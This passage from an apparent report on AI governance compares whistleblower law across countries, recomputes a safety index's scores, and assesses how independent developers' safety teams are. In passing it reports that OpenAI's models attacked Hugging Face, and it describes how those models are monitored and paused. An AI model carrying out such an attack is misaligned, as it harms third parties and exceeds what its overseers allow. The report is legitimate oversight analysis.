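| California | Staff responsible for serious AI risks, and all employees who report breaches of law | Catastrophic risks only, and only for risk staff | Attorney general and federal authorities, or any government agency for breaches of law | Not covered | Court orders, with the burden on the employer once a link is shown |
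| Illinois | Any employee | Yes | Government agencies | Not covered | Reinstatement, back pay and legal costs |
| New York | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes | Public bodies, usually after the employer | Not covered | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| France | Anyone who learns of a problem through work | Yes, as a threat to the public interest | Regulators, courts, the ombudsman and the EU's AI Office | Under strict conditions | Reinstatement, with retaliation presumed |
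| Britain | Most workers | Yes, as a danger to health or safety | Listed regulators | Under strict conditions | Uncapped compensation and interim pay |
| China | Depends on the field | Not clearly | Regulators in each field | High risk of punishment | Reinstatement or double severance |

An ordinary employee of Mistral has stronger legal protection than one at OpenAI in San Francisco, although Mistral received an F for governance and OpenAI a C. The grades may still be fair, since they also reflect policies and conduct.

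### One engineer in four cities

An engineer at a large developer tests a new model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a chemical weapon. Her manager leaves the result out of the safety report for the directors, and the model is due for release in ten days.

**In California**, she is a covered employee because testing for such dangers is her job. The danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk if she reasonably believes that one attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. She doesn't have to show that the company has broken the law. This helps her because SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish a summary of its test results until the release. If the company left this result out of the summary or made a misleading statement about the risk, she could report that as well.

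The anonymous internal channel may be too slow, since the directors might not see the whistleblower's report for three months. She would do better to go straight to a director or the attorney general. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million but doesn't explicitly let the attorney general block a release. A federal authority might be more useful, given that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. If she went to a newspaper instead, SB 53 would not protect her.

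**In Paris** she can report to the AI Office on the day she finds out, using its anonymous tool. Withholding the result probably breaches the AI Act, and French law protects her even if it does not. The office can demand documents and restrict the model, but it may not act within ten days. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, she would have a good argument for going to the press before the release, because nobody could recall them afterwards. This would be risky, because a court might later decide that the danger was not imminent or obvious enough.

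**In London** the law clearly protects her if she tells her employer, and she could tell a director instead of her manager. Telling the AI Security Institute would make practical sense because its staff would understand the test, but she would have to meet the stricter conditions unless the government has added the institute to its list. She would probably meet them because her manager has already concealed the result. She could also use the EU's reporting tool if the company plans to sell the model in Europe, but a British tribunal would decide whether she was protected under British law.

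**In Beijing** her safest course is to report inside the company or to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules, so it may have more power than California's attorney general to stop the release. Her case would be stronger if the company had also hidden the result from the regulator during a required security assessment. If the company dismissed her, she would have to rely on employment law. If she worked for Alibaba, she could also send a tip to the American securities regulator, because the company lists shares in New York. But in the *Siemens* case (2014), an American appeals court held that the 2010 financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, did not protect an employee who worked in China from retaliation. The tip could also expose her to prosecution in China.

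A Beijing developer could remove part of this disadvantage without new legislation. It could promise in its employment contracts that it will not dismiss or demote anyone who reports a dangerous capability to a director or a Chinese regulator, and that such a report does not breach its confidentiality rules. Chinese labour arbitrators and courts enforce employment contracts, so the engineer could rely on the promise. A rater should give it more credit than the same promise in a French contract, where it would mostly repeat the law.

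## Scoring a company's reporting channels and its record

A company can treat people who report dangers better or worse than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute judges this by scoring the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy and collecting public evidence of how the company has treated people who spoke up. Both methods tend to produce misleading results for companies that publish little or employ few people.

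### How the policy score works

The institute's staff rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, entering 0 wherever they found no information. The items form five groups, and a company's total is the average of its five group averages, so an item in a small group counts for more than an item in a large one. The table illustrates this weighting with Anthropic's results.

| Group | Number of items | Share of the total per item | Anthropic's average |
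|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 2.5% | 8.25 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 2.9% | 7 |
| Investigations | 5 | 4% | 3 |
| System governance and quality checks | 5 | 4% | 0 |
| AI safety | 4 | 5% | 10 |

Anthropic's five averages add up to 28.25. Dividing by five gives 5.65, which rounds to the published 5.7.

A perfect score on one AI safety item adds 0.5 to the total, twice as much as a perfect score on a reporting channel item. This weighting suits a rating of AI developers, but a rater who copies the method should choose the weights deliberately. The system governance group, which covers matters such as effectiveness statistics, data retention and outside certification, lowers every company's total. Eight of the nine companies scored 0 on every item in it, and Meta's training earned it a group average of 2.

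Three of the published totals do not match the item scores.

| Company | Published total | Total recomputed from the items |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mistral earned four points, two for anonymous reporting and two for the scope of its policy. Across eight items, that gives a group average of 0.5, and the other four groups average 0, so its total is 0.1. Mistral's published group averages and total are identical to Alibaba's, which suggests a copying error. xAI's published figures match the item scores that the Future of Life Institute gave it in the previous edition. Google's published average for AI safety is 9, as it was in that edition, although all four items in that group now score 10.

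These errors are small, but correcting them puts Google ahead of Anthropic and widens the gap between Alibaba and Mistral, whose policies had appeared equally good. Anyone can find such errors with a spreadsheet because the institute publishes its item scores. Raters who publish only totals probably make similar errors that nobody catches.

The item scores are harder to check. In the previous edition, OpenAI, Google and Meta each scored 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets an investigator question a whistleblower without learning their identity. In July 2026 all three scored 0. Their arrangements may have changed, or the institute's staff may have applied the item more strictly, but the grading sheet doesn't include reasons for individual scores. With its old score on this item, OpenAI would have totalled 5.6, almost level with Anthropic. Differences of a few tenths between the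 leading companies therefore mean very little.

Meta's total rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions, mostly because its scores on the four AI safety items went from 0 on all of them to 10 on three. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta was still developing its protocols for reporting AI risks. Under these protocols, all reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer also approves Meta's releases, so a report about a reckless release would go to the person who had approved it. A rater should give little or no credit for a protocol until it is in force, and should reserve full marks for one that lets staff bypass the executive concerned.

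### Rescoring Z.ai

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Z.ai, which had skipped the survey questions on the subject. It scored the company 0 on every item and wrote that Z.ai had no clear whistleblowing channel.

Z.ai had in fact described one. Its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* says that the Sunshine Management Committee, made up of senior managers, has a dedicated email address for reports. The company says that it lets staff report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. A special fund pays cash rewards to people who give their names and provide key evidence that the company can verify. FinancialReports' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, an index of the company's filings under its legal name, dates the report's release to 19 April 2026, more than six weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

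Z.ai's reporting channel should count toward its score even though it is part of the company's work against bribery and corruption, because the institute scored Meta partly on its harassment policy and Alibaba on a general code of ethics.

The table shows the scores Z.ai would receive if it were graded like other companies with similar evidence. The institute does not explain individual scores, so the matches are inferences from the evidence it lists.

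| Item | Z.ai's new score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple reporting channels | 2 | Alibaba received 2 for directing staff to a compliance officer |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 2 | Mistral received 2 for stating that it has an anonymous channel |
| Broad but clear scope | 2 | Mistral received 2 for a channel covering "potential issues or fraud concerns" |
| Ban on retaliation | 2 | Alibaba received 2 for a short ban without examples |
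| Designated impartial receiver | 2 | Alibaba received 2 for its compliance officer |

The three channel items add up to 6, which gives their group an average of 0.75. The ban on retaliation gives its group an average of 2/7, or about 0.29, and the receiver gives its group an average of 2/5, or 0.4. The other two groups stay at 0. The five averages add up to 1.44, so their mean is about 0.3.

Other raters could reasonably score Z.ai differently. Alibaba also received 2 for the range of people its code protects and 2 for making the code accessible. A generous rater who gave Z.ai the same two scores, even though its description is much shorter than a code, would reach a total of 0.4. A strict rater might not consider a committee of senior managers impartial, which would lower the total to 0.2. All three results put Z.ai between Mistral's corrected 0.1 and Alibaba's 0.5.

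The cash rewards add no points to the score because none of the 29 items covers them. They may encourage people to report, and a named informant is easier to question and to protect. But they also encourage staff to reveal their identities to a group of senior managers, who may be the people the staff need protection from.

This rescoring illustrates a method and doesn't imply that Z.ai has a good system for reporting AI dangers. Suppose an engineer there finds that her manager has hidden a dangerous test result. She could email the Sunshine Management Committee, but Z.ai's description of it doesn't mention AI safety, so she couldn't be sure that the committee would see the matter as its responsibility or that the promised protection would apply. Some of the managers who received her email might also want the model released on time. Z.ai's ethics committee also sets up complaint channels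 when a service launches, but these seem to be meant for users. A rater should ask whether staff can use them to challenge a model the ethics committee has approved.

Z.ai could raise its score much more by extending its reporting channel. If it published a rule protecting anyone who reports the suppression of a safety evaluation or the deception of a regulator, it could earn up to 10 on one AI safety item. A 10 would add 0.5 to its total, more than all the evidence in its current report adds. Answering the survey questions would also help, as it did for Google.

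### What Hong Kong's listing code expects

Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, which gives raters another way to check its policy. Provision D.2.6 of the exchange's corporate governance code, on whistleblowing, took effect in January 2022. The law firm MinterEllison (2024) says it calls for a policy and system that let employees, customers, suppliers and others who deal with the company confidentially and anonymously raise concerns about "possible improprieties in any matter related to the issuer" (the listed company).

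That wording covers an executive who hides a test result from the directors. It probably does not cover a risk that the whole board has knowingly accepted, because taking such a risk may be unwise without being improper.

The provision also specifies that reports should go to the audit committee, or to another designated committee with a majority of independent non-executive directors. This matters, for example, when a complaint is about the chief executive. People who work for him would find it hard to investigate him, whereas independent directors can question him and take the matter to the full board.

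D.2.6 is a "comply or explain" provision, so a company may depart from it if it gives a reasoned explanation. Charltons' *Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rule Changes Effective 1 July 2025* (2025) distinguishes the code's provisions from disclosure requirements, which every listed company must meet, and from recommended practices, which are voluntary. KPMG's *Whistleblower 2022* (2022) calls whistleblowing programmes a mandatory part of the code, but also says that a company risks breaching the listing rules if it departs from a provision without giving reasons. Companies must state in their annual and interim reports whether they have complied.

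Z.ai, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, made such a statement in its annual results announcement of 31 March 2026, saying it had "strictly complied" with all applicable provisions since its listing on 8 January 2026. The code did not apply to it in 2025 because it had not yet listed.

The channel in Z.ai's ESG report only partly fits D.2.6. It offers anonymity, and suppliers have their own complaint channels. But it covers only corruption, rather than every matter related to the company, and managers run it. The Stock Exchange of Hong Kong advises that the audit committee, or another committee with an independent majority, should monitor how the policy works, and it accepts that other staff may handle individual reports. Z.ai's audit committee supervises the company's anti-corruption work as a whole, which may be enough to meet the exchange's expectations. The exchange adds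 that complaints about senior managers or directors may need to be handled by someone with enough seniority and independence.

Z.ai may therefore have a broader policy that its ESG report leaves out, or it may have overstated its compliance. The separate corporate governance report in Knowledge Atlas Technology's annual report for 2025 is the natural place to look for the policy's scope and the committee that receives reports. If that doesn't settle the matter, a rater should ask the company for the policy itself. The company would find it hard to refuse, because the exchange's guidance says that companies should publish the policy on their websites.

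A rater should also check who sits on the audit committee. Z.ai had only the minimum three independent directors, and FinancialReports lists a 6 May 2026 announcement that one of them had resigned. Hong Kong's rules normally give a company three months to fill such a gap. Until the seat is filled, fewer independent people can receive a complaint about management.

D.2.6 can also help score other companies. Alibaba Group has had a primary listing in Hong Kong since August 2024, so its latest annual report should show whether it has a current whistleblowing policy. The report would be much better evidence than the 2014 code the institute relied on.

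A policy that followed the exchange's guidance closely would earn points on many of the index's general items. The guidance covers confidentiality, retaliation, training, secure records and regular reviews, and recommends giving examples of major and minor misconduct. However, it sets no deadline for replying to the whistleblower and doesn't mention AI, appeals or disclosure to the press. Compliance with D.2.6 is therefore good evidence that a company has a working general channel, but weak evidence that it protects someone who reports a dangerous model.

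### Comparing documented disputes

The institute asks reviewers to give a company's conduct in the last 24 months twice the weight of its older conduct, so that companies get credit for reforming. The table shows the main disputes the institute lists.

| Company | Dispute | Subject | What is known of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An AI engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel | Use of AI | Google disputes his account |
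| Google | A senior sales employee said she lost her job for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct | Workplace conduct | A judge dismissed all her claims |
| Google | A former cloud director says a supervisor blacklisted him after he reported misconduct | Workplace conduct | He filed a complaint in November 2025 |
| OpenAI | The company dismissed an executive after she opposed an erotica feature in ChatGPT | Product safety | The two sides disagree about the reason |
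| Meta | The company enforced a non-disparagement agreement against the author of a memoir | Company conduct | An arbitrator ruled for Meta in an emergency decision |
| Alibaba | The company dismissed a woman who had publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault | Workplace conduct | A former vice president also sued her for defamation |

Google has the most entries, but they are weak evidence that it punishes people for reporting AI dangers. Two of the three are unrelated to AI, and a judge rejected one of those. The engineer's claim is more relevant because it concerns how the military uses Google's models, though protesting a policy is different from reporting that a model is dangerous.

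Meta's one entry for a current dispute is more serious. Nobody denies that Meta tried to stop a former director from promoting her memoir, so a rater doesn't have to decide whom to believe. Her lawyer says the restriction prevents him from promoting it too. The institute also notes that the National Labor Relations Board, an American agency that protects workers' right to act together, had ruled that earlier Meta confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal. A researcher who leaves Meta with worries about a model would have good reason to fear the company's lawyers, even though the memoir was not about AI safety.

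A rater should record the contested dismissal at OpenAI as unresolved and look at what the company did next. The company could, for example, publish the findings of an outside investigation or change how it handles objections to a launch. Immediately after describing the dismissal, the institute's entry repeats a line from the previous edition saying there had been no known retaliation incidents since mid-2025. Raters who reuse old text need to check that it is still true.

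The Alibaba case is from 2021, so it should count for less than recent cases. But the former vice president's defamation suit still matters because it shows that a person who speaks out in China may have to defend herself against individual managers as well as her employer. A company can reduce this risk by promising to pay the legal costs of anyone sued over a report made in good faith.

Raters should weigh these disputes rather than count them. Court findings and acts the company admits should weigh more than allegations, and cases about AI safety should weigh more than cases about office conduct. Even a case unrelated to AI safety can be useful if it reveals a general practice, such as using contracts to enforce silence.

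### What an empty record means

The blank records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral may seem reassuring, but simple arithmetic shows how little information they contain.

A rater who rewards Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral for having no public disputes is mostly rewarding them for being small. Alphabet has about 190,000 employees, and the institute lists three disputes at Google over roughly two years. Z.ai had 937 employees at the end of 2025, according to its ESG report. If its staff were as likely as Google's to end up in a public dispute, Z.ai would have about a 1.5% chance of even one case in two years. If they were ten times as likely, it would still have about an 86% chance of no cases. DeepSeek and Mistral are also small, so the same applies to them.

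At a larger company, a blank record could reflect good management, frightened staff or censorship, and each leaves different traces. If the company handles concerns well, staff use the internal channels, managers act on some of the reports, and the people who made them stay. If staff are frightened, they report almost nothing internally and few say they trust the channels. Censorship may leave screenshots of deleted posts, or complaints that first appear on foreign websites.

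Restrictions on staff can also indicate how freely they can raise concerns. In March 2025, journalists reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, which limited their travel abroad. If so, they may have been reluctant to speak to outsiders about anything. The institute's entry on DeepSeek's reporting culture does not mention this.

A rater should also examine departures. Z.ai reports that 445 employees left in 2025, a large number for a company of its size. Most of them probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer, but any of them might know about a safety problem, so the rater should ask what they had to sign. The rater should also ask how Z.ai calculated its turnover rate of 28.64%, which is hard to reconcile with its headcount.

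The institute knew of no retaliation at Anthropic since mid-2025, so Anthropic's recent record is almost as empty as Z.ai's. But Anthropic publishes its policy, and in 2024 it publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Former employees can therefore criticise it more safely, which makes their silence somewhat better evidence that they have little to complain about. Silence is much weaker evidence at a company with secret contracts and no published policy.

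The institute's best-practice notes treat a lack of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that companies with few leaks resolve problems internally. This inference holds only where staff could leak safely. Where disclosure can lead to prison, a rater should expect few leaks from good and bad companies alike.

### The Pangu allegations

A case at Huawei shows that Chinese AI developers' records are not always blank, and that raters may miss the evidence. Huawei, which develops the Pangu family of models, is not one of the nine companies in the index. In early July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, arguing that Huawei had derived one Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen instead of training it from scratch. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this and said it had followed the licences of any open-source code it used.

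Soon after, someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team posted a long statement in Chinese on the same website. The author alleged that colleagues under pressure to catch up had passed off competitors' models as Huawei's own work, and that others had left the company in frustration. The statement spread quickly on Chinese social media and reached the international press. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity, and Huawei does not appear to have answered the statement in detail or said whether it investigated.

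A rater could not fairly score this as retaliation, because there is no public evidence that Huawei punished anyone. The allegation itself is also unproven, so the rater should record it as an unresolved complaint about honesty and ask Huawei who investigated it and whether they were independent of the Pangu team. If Huawei showed that an independent team had investigated the complaint and published its main findings, the case could count in its favour.

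The allegation is relevant to safety even though it did not concern a dangerous capability. A company that misdescribes where a model came from may also misdescribe how it tested the model, and regulators who rely on the company's account could be misled about both.

The author chose anonymity and a foreign website, which is consistent with distrust of the channels at home. But the author may have tried an internal channel first, so one anonymous post doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Raters will miss this kind of evidence if they look only at English-language newspapers and court records, so they should also search Chinese social media, code-sharing sites and professional networks where staff post anonymously. They should apply the same standard of proof to what they find there as to a leak from an American company.

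### Evidence to request

Companies can give raters better evidence than a blank record without identifying anyone who made a report. Raters should ask every company for the same five things.

1. **How many reports did staff make?** The company should separate AI safety from matters such as harassment and expenses, and give the share of reports that were anonymous. Companies that use NAVEX, a large provider of reporting hotlines, typically receive about 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees, so a company of Z.ai's size might expect about 14. Habits differ between countries, but a channel that receives nothing for two years probably has a problem.
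2. **What happened afterwards?** Useful figures include the share of reports that investigators upheld, how long they took, and how many led to a change in a model or a release. The company should also say how many of the people who reported were still employed there a year later. None of the nine companies scored any points for monitoring retaliation for 12 months after an investigation, so few can probably answer this yet.
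3. **What do staff say in surveys?** The company should give the exact question, the response rate and the name of the outside body that ran the survey. It should report safety staff separately if there are enough of them to stay anonymous. An average of 80% across the company could hide a safety team in which most people are afraid to speak.
4. **What do people sign?** The rater should ask for the standard employment, confidentiality and severance agreements. The main things to look for are an exception for safety reports and any clause that lets the company take back shares from a critic. A promise not to enforce old agreements matters too, because people who left years ago may still feel bound by them.
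5. **Do staff representatives have a role?** A union or works council, which is a body that employees elect to represent them within a company, can pass on a concern without revealing who raised it.

Some large companies already publish part of this information. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Small developers may worry that such figures would identify someone, but they could combine several years of figures or let an outside auditor confirm them privately.

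The role of staff representatives depends heavily on the country. In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer needs the council's agreement to many rules on staff conduct, which can include reporting procedures. Council members also have strong protection from dismissal. In France, companies with at least 11 employees must generally hold elections for a staff committee, and employers must consult it before adopting a whistleblowing procedure. Mistral states that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel. It could support this claim by publishing the policy and the date it consulted its committee.

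Unions can also raise concerns about how a company uses its models. In 2025, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a union, partly because of the company's military contracts. A union can press management on such an issue without any one employee taking the risk alone, but it may be less helpful on technical questions, such as whether a test was sound.

Employers in China must hold discussions with employees or their representatives, and consult the union, before adopting rules that directly affect staff. Z.ai could therefore show that staff had a say in its reporting rules. But party organisations lead the unions in private firms, and managers often hold union posts, so consultation alone is weak evidence of independence. A company in any country should earn credit for a union or works council only if staff can bring a safety concern to that body in confidence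 and it can take the concern to someone with the power to act.

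## Scoring the independence of safety teams

A company's own safety team will usually be the first to know when a model is dangerous. Its members test models, build safeguards and study how models misbehave. Their employer also wants to sell those models, so a rater needs to know what happens when the team reports a danger.

Nobody outside a company can observe whether its researchers think independently. However, a company could easily disclose five facts about their position:

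1. Who appoints the head of safety, and who can dismiss that person?
2. To whom does the head of safety report?
3. Who sets the team's budget, including its share of computing power?
4. Can the team block a release?
5. Who can overrule the team, and does anyone have to write down why?

Computing power matters because safety work competes with products for the same chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. An executive short of chips could weaken that monitoring by cutting its computing power, without dismissing anyone.

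### Doing safety work and checking it

Raters should distinguish the team that does safety work from the body that checks it. Suppose a team spends four months building a filter to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Its members understand the filter best, but they probably want to believe it works, so someone else should decide whether it is good enough.

According to OpenAI (2025), its safety teams do research, set usage policies and monitor how people use its models. The board's safety committee checks that work, as does the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company.

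The safety team mainly needs money, access to models and protection from retaliation, while the body that checks its work mainly needs power. A company can have a large, well-funded safety team whose findings nobody has to act on, or a powerful committee with no one to run its tests.

A dispute in August 2026 shows why raters should not rely on team names. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead work on areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

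This arrangement could work well if Jain sees all the risks together and can take them to the top of the company. But the public documents may not reflect it yet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lets a "Head of Preparedness" propose changes to the framework, so a rater should ask whether anyone still holds that post.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is unusually clear about who is in charge. The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The leadership also decides how much money and staff the safety work gets.

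Before a release that falls under the framework, the group reviews the test results. It can recommend the release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. The leadership can reject this advice or decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to override the group. That would help less if the chief executive still chose the members every year, because a member who blocked a profitable release in March might not be reappointed the following January. OpenAI should also protect the members' terms, for example by requiring the board's safety committee to approve appointments and removals.

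The framework is stronger on records. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A researcher could learn that the company had released a model against the group's advice. But the promise about internal records doesn't cover the leadership's reasons for rejecting that advice. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may shorten or redact it. The leadership could close this gap with very little effort by sending the board's safety committee a one-page explanation after every rejection.

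Events in 2026 tested these arrangements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes how two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees could warn people with the power to act but had no way to make them use it.

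After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for its hacking ability. OpenAI doesn't identify who made these decisions, so a rater can't credit them to the Safety Advisory Group.

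Safety staff have also gained some power over training. If OpenAI's monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines on the evidence it should have before it continues training its most advanced models. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to respond. The head of safety, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice president then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run.

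An individual veto is strong because two research leaders cannot outvote the head of safety. However, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and this veto covers training runs but not releases. A head of safety who could lose their job for using the veto might also hesitate to use it.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the third had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they followed the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety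 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* covers the company's response.

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, and any company must be able to dismiss a researcher who has betrayed its trust. A rater can instead check whether anyone independent of the managers had to approve the dismissals. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, among others. If neither body had a say beforehand, OpenAI's managers can remove the people whose evidence those bodies depend on.

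OpenAI is also late in rewriting the framework by its own standard. It had expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it decided that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it was still working on the update. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

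### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives much of its internal safety checking to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created by its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer oversees how the company carries out the policy, makes sure this work has enough resources, and approves decisions on training and release. The officer also receives reports of breaches and must tell the board about serious ones.

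The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer approves decisions alongside the chief executive, while the group advises on them. The officer has a veto if both the officer and the chief executive have to agree, so a rater should check what happens under the current policy when they disagree.

The officer is less independent than this power suggests. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. His independence is helped by the fact that a co-founder is hard to dismiss, but he also helps lead the research that produces the models and owns a large stake in the company. If he still holds the post, he is partly checking his own work. An officer with no research or product duties, whom only the board could remove, would score better even if less senior.

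An officer's veto also depends on the company's safety policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Officers at these companies may now have to argue that a pause is wise, where before they could have cited a clear duty to pause.

For Google DeepMind, a rater should record the power to block a release as unknown, because the institute's reviewers could not tell which body could do so without the executives' agreement. Meta's reporting line is a clearer weakness because it runs from the Director of Alignment and Risk to the executive who approves releases. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but that finding predates xAI's new framework.

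### Chinese ethics committees and security units

Chinese developers often have bodies with unfamiliar names that may do some of this work. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* describes a Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee, which reviews models for approval before development and again before launch. On paper, this committee has a stronger role than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

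China's national rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, give such committees some legal support. Organisations that do ethically sensitive research in fields including AI must set one up. The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in ethics or law, and someone from outside the organisation. The organisation must provide staff, space and money, and protect the committee's independence. Members with a conflict of interest must step aside.

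A minority of members can block a project because approval at a full meeting normally requires two-thirds of those present. When everyone on a seven-member committee attends, five must agree, so three can block a project. At the minimum attendance of five, two can block it. An organisation that goes ahead without a required approval can face penalties.

But the company normally chooses the members, and one outsider among six employees can't block anything alone. A rater would need to know who sits on Z.ai's committee and whether they also run research or sales, but the ESG report's account of the committee doesn't include this. Z.ai discloses that it spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, but this figure doesn't separate out safety spending.

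The committee's stated work mostly concerns content, privacy and fairness. During training, Z.ai removes personal information from its data, gives more weight to mainstream media, and aligns its labelling rules with "core socialist values". Its output filters use a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The company also has a team that simulates attacks on its systems, forbids the use of its technology in lethal autonomous weapons, and tries to prevent the use of its models for cyberattacks. These last measures come closest to catastrophic risk, but the report doesn't show that the committee has examined whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack.

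Z.ai has a separate Security, Compliance and Technical Assurance Committee, with subcommittees for information security, data security and personal information. Its members come from both compliance and business teams. The committee could help prevent model theft, which matters for safety, but its description doesn't mention any role in deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

China's algorithm filing system may be another source of independence. Companies whose online services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the internet regulator. In the filing, they name a person responsible for algorithm security and describe the unit that handles it, including its staff and duties. The public register shows that a company has filed but leaves out most of these details.

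The rules don't require the responsible person to be independent of product managers, so a company could name the executive in charge of the product. A rater should ask for the part of the filing that names this person and compare it with the company's organisation chart. If one person is responsible for both security and user growth, the rater should give the unit little credit.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul in May 2024. In both, companies promise to test for severe threats and to build organisational structures for the security of advanced models. The Chinese commitments cover data, infrastructure and open-source models in more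 detail, while the Seoul commitments concentrate on danger levels that companies should not cross.

Singer notes that a think tank under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese commitments, and that earlier pledges from the same industry alliance foreshadowed regulation. Companies may therefore take the commitments more seriously than their voluntary status suggests. The alliance issued a revised version in July 2025, so a rater should check which version a company signed. A signature on either version shows only that the company promised to have a safety structure.

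| Arrangement | Main subjects | Does it cover catastrophic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's ethics committee | Content, privacy and fairness | Not shown |
| Z.ai's security and compliance committee | Information security and personal data | Only indirectly, by protecting models from theft |
| National ethics review rules | Research ethics, including whether AI is reliable and controllable | They could, but don't name them |
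| Algorithm filing | Services that can influence public opinion | Not specifically |
| Commitments of December 2024 | Testing, data, infrastructure and open-source models | Partly, without the red lines of the Seoul set |

Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do so at the summit. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to assign responsibility and sufficient resources for carrying it out. Neither company had published a framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026. This is fair evidence against both, because they had accepted the standard themselves.

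### Substitutes for small European firms

A startup with twelve employees can't have a separate safety department, and a rater shouldn't expect one. The same person may train and test the model, but someone else still needs to check the result.

European data protection law requires many companies that handle personal data to have a data protection officer, who can be an employee or an outside contractor. The officer reports directly to top management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and has a right to the necessary resources. The company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. An AI startup could give a part-time safety officer the same protections by contract. This would satisfy the first three of the five observations, but the startup would have to add a veto, which data protection officers don't have.

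An outside reviewer could also test each major model and have the right to publish the main findings after, say, 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Reviewers usually can't stop a release, but a chief executive who knows that customers will read the findings has a reason to take them seriously.

Reviewers have a reason to soften their findings if they want to be hired again. A startup can reduce this pressure by signing a three-year contract and paying the full fee even if the findings are bad. It should also promise the reviewer early access to the model, since a test that starts the day before a launch can change very little. A right to comment in private deserves much less credit than these commitments.

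A cheaper option is for the company to make one non-executive director responsible for AI safety, with a small budget for expert advice and the right to postpone a release until the next board meeting. This could work well if the director understands the tests or can pay someone who does, but not if the director represents an investor who needs the company to grow quickly.

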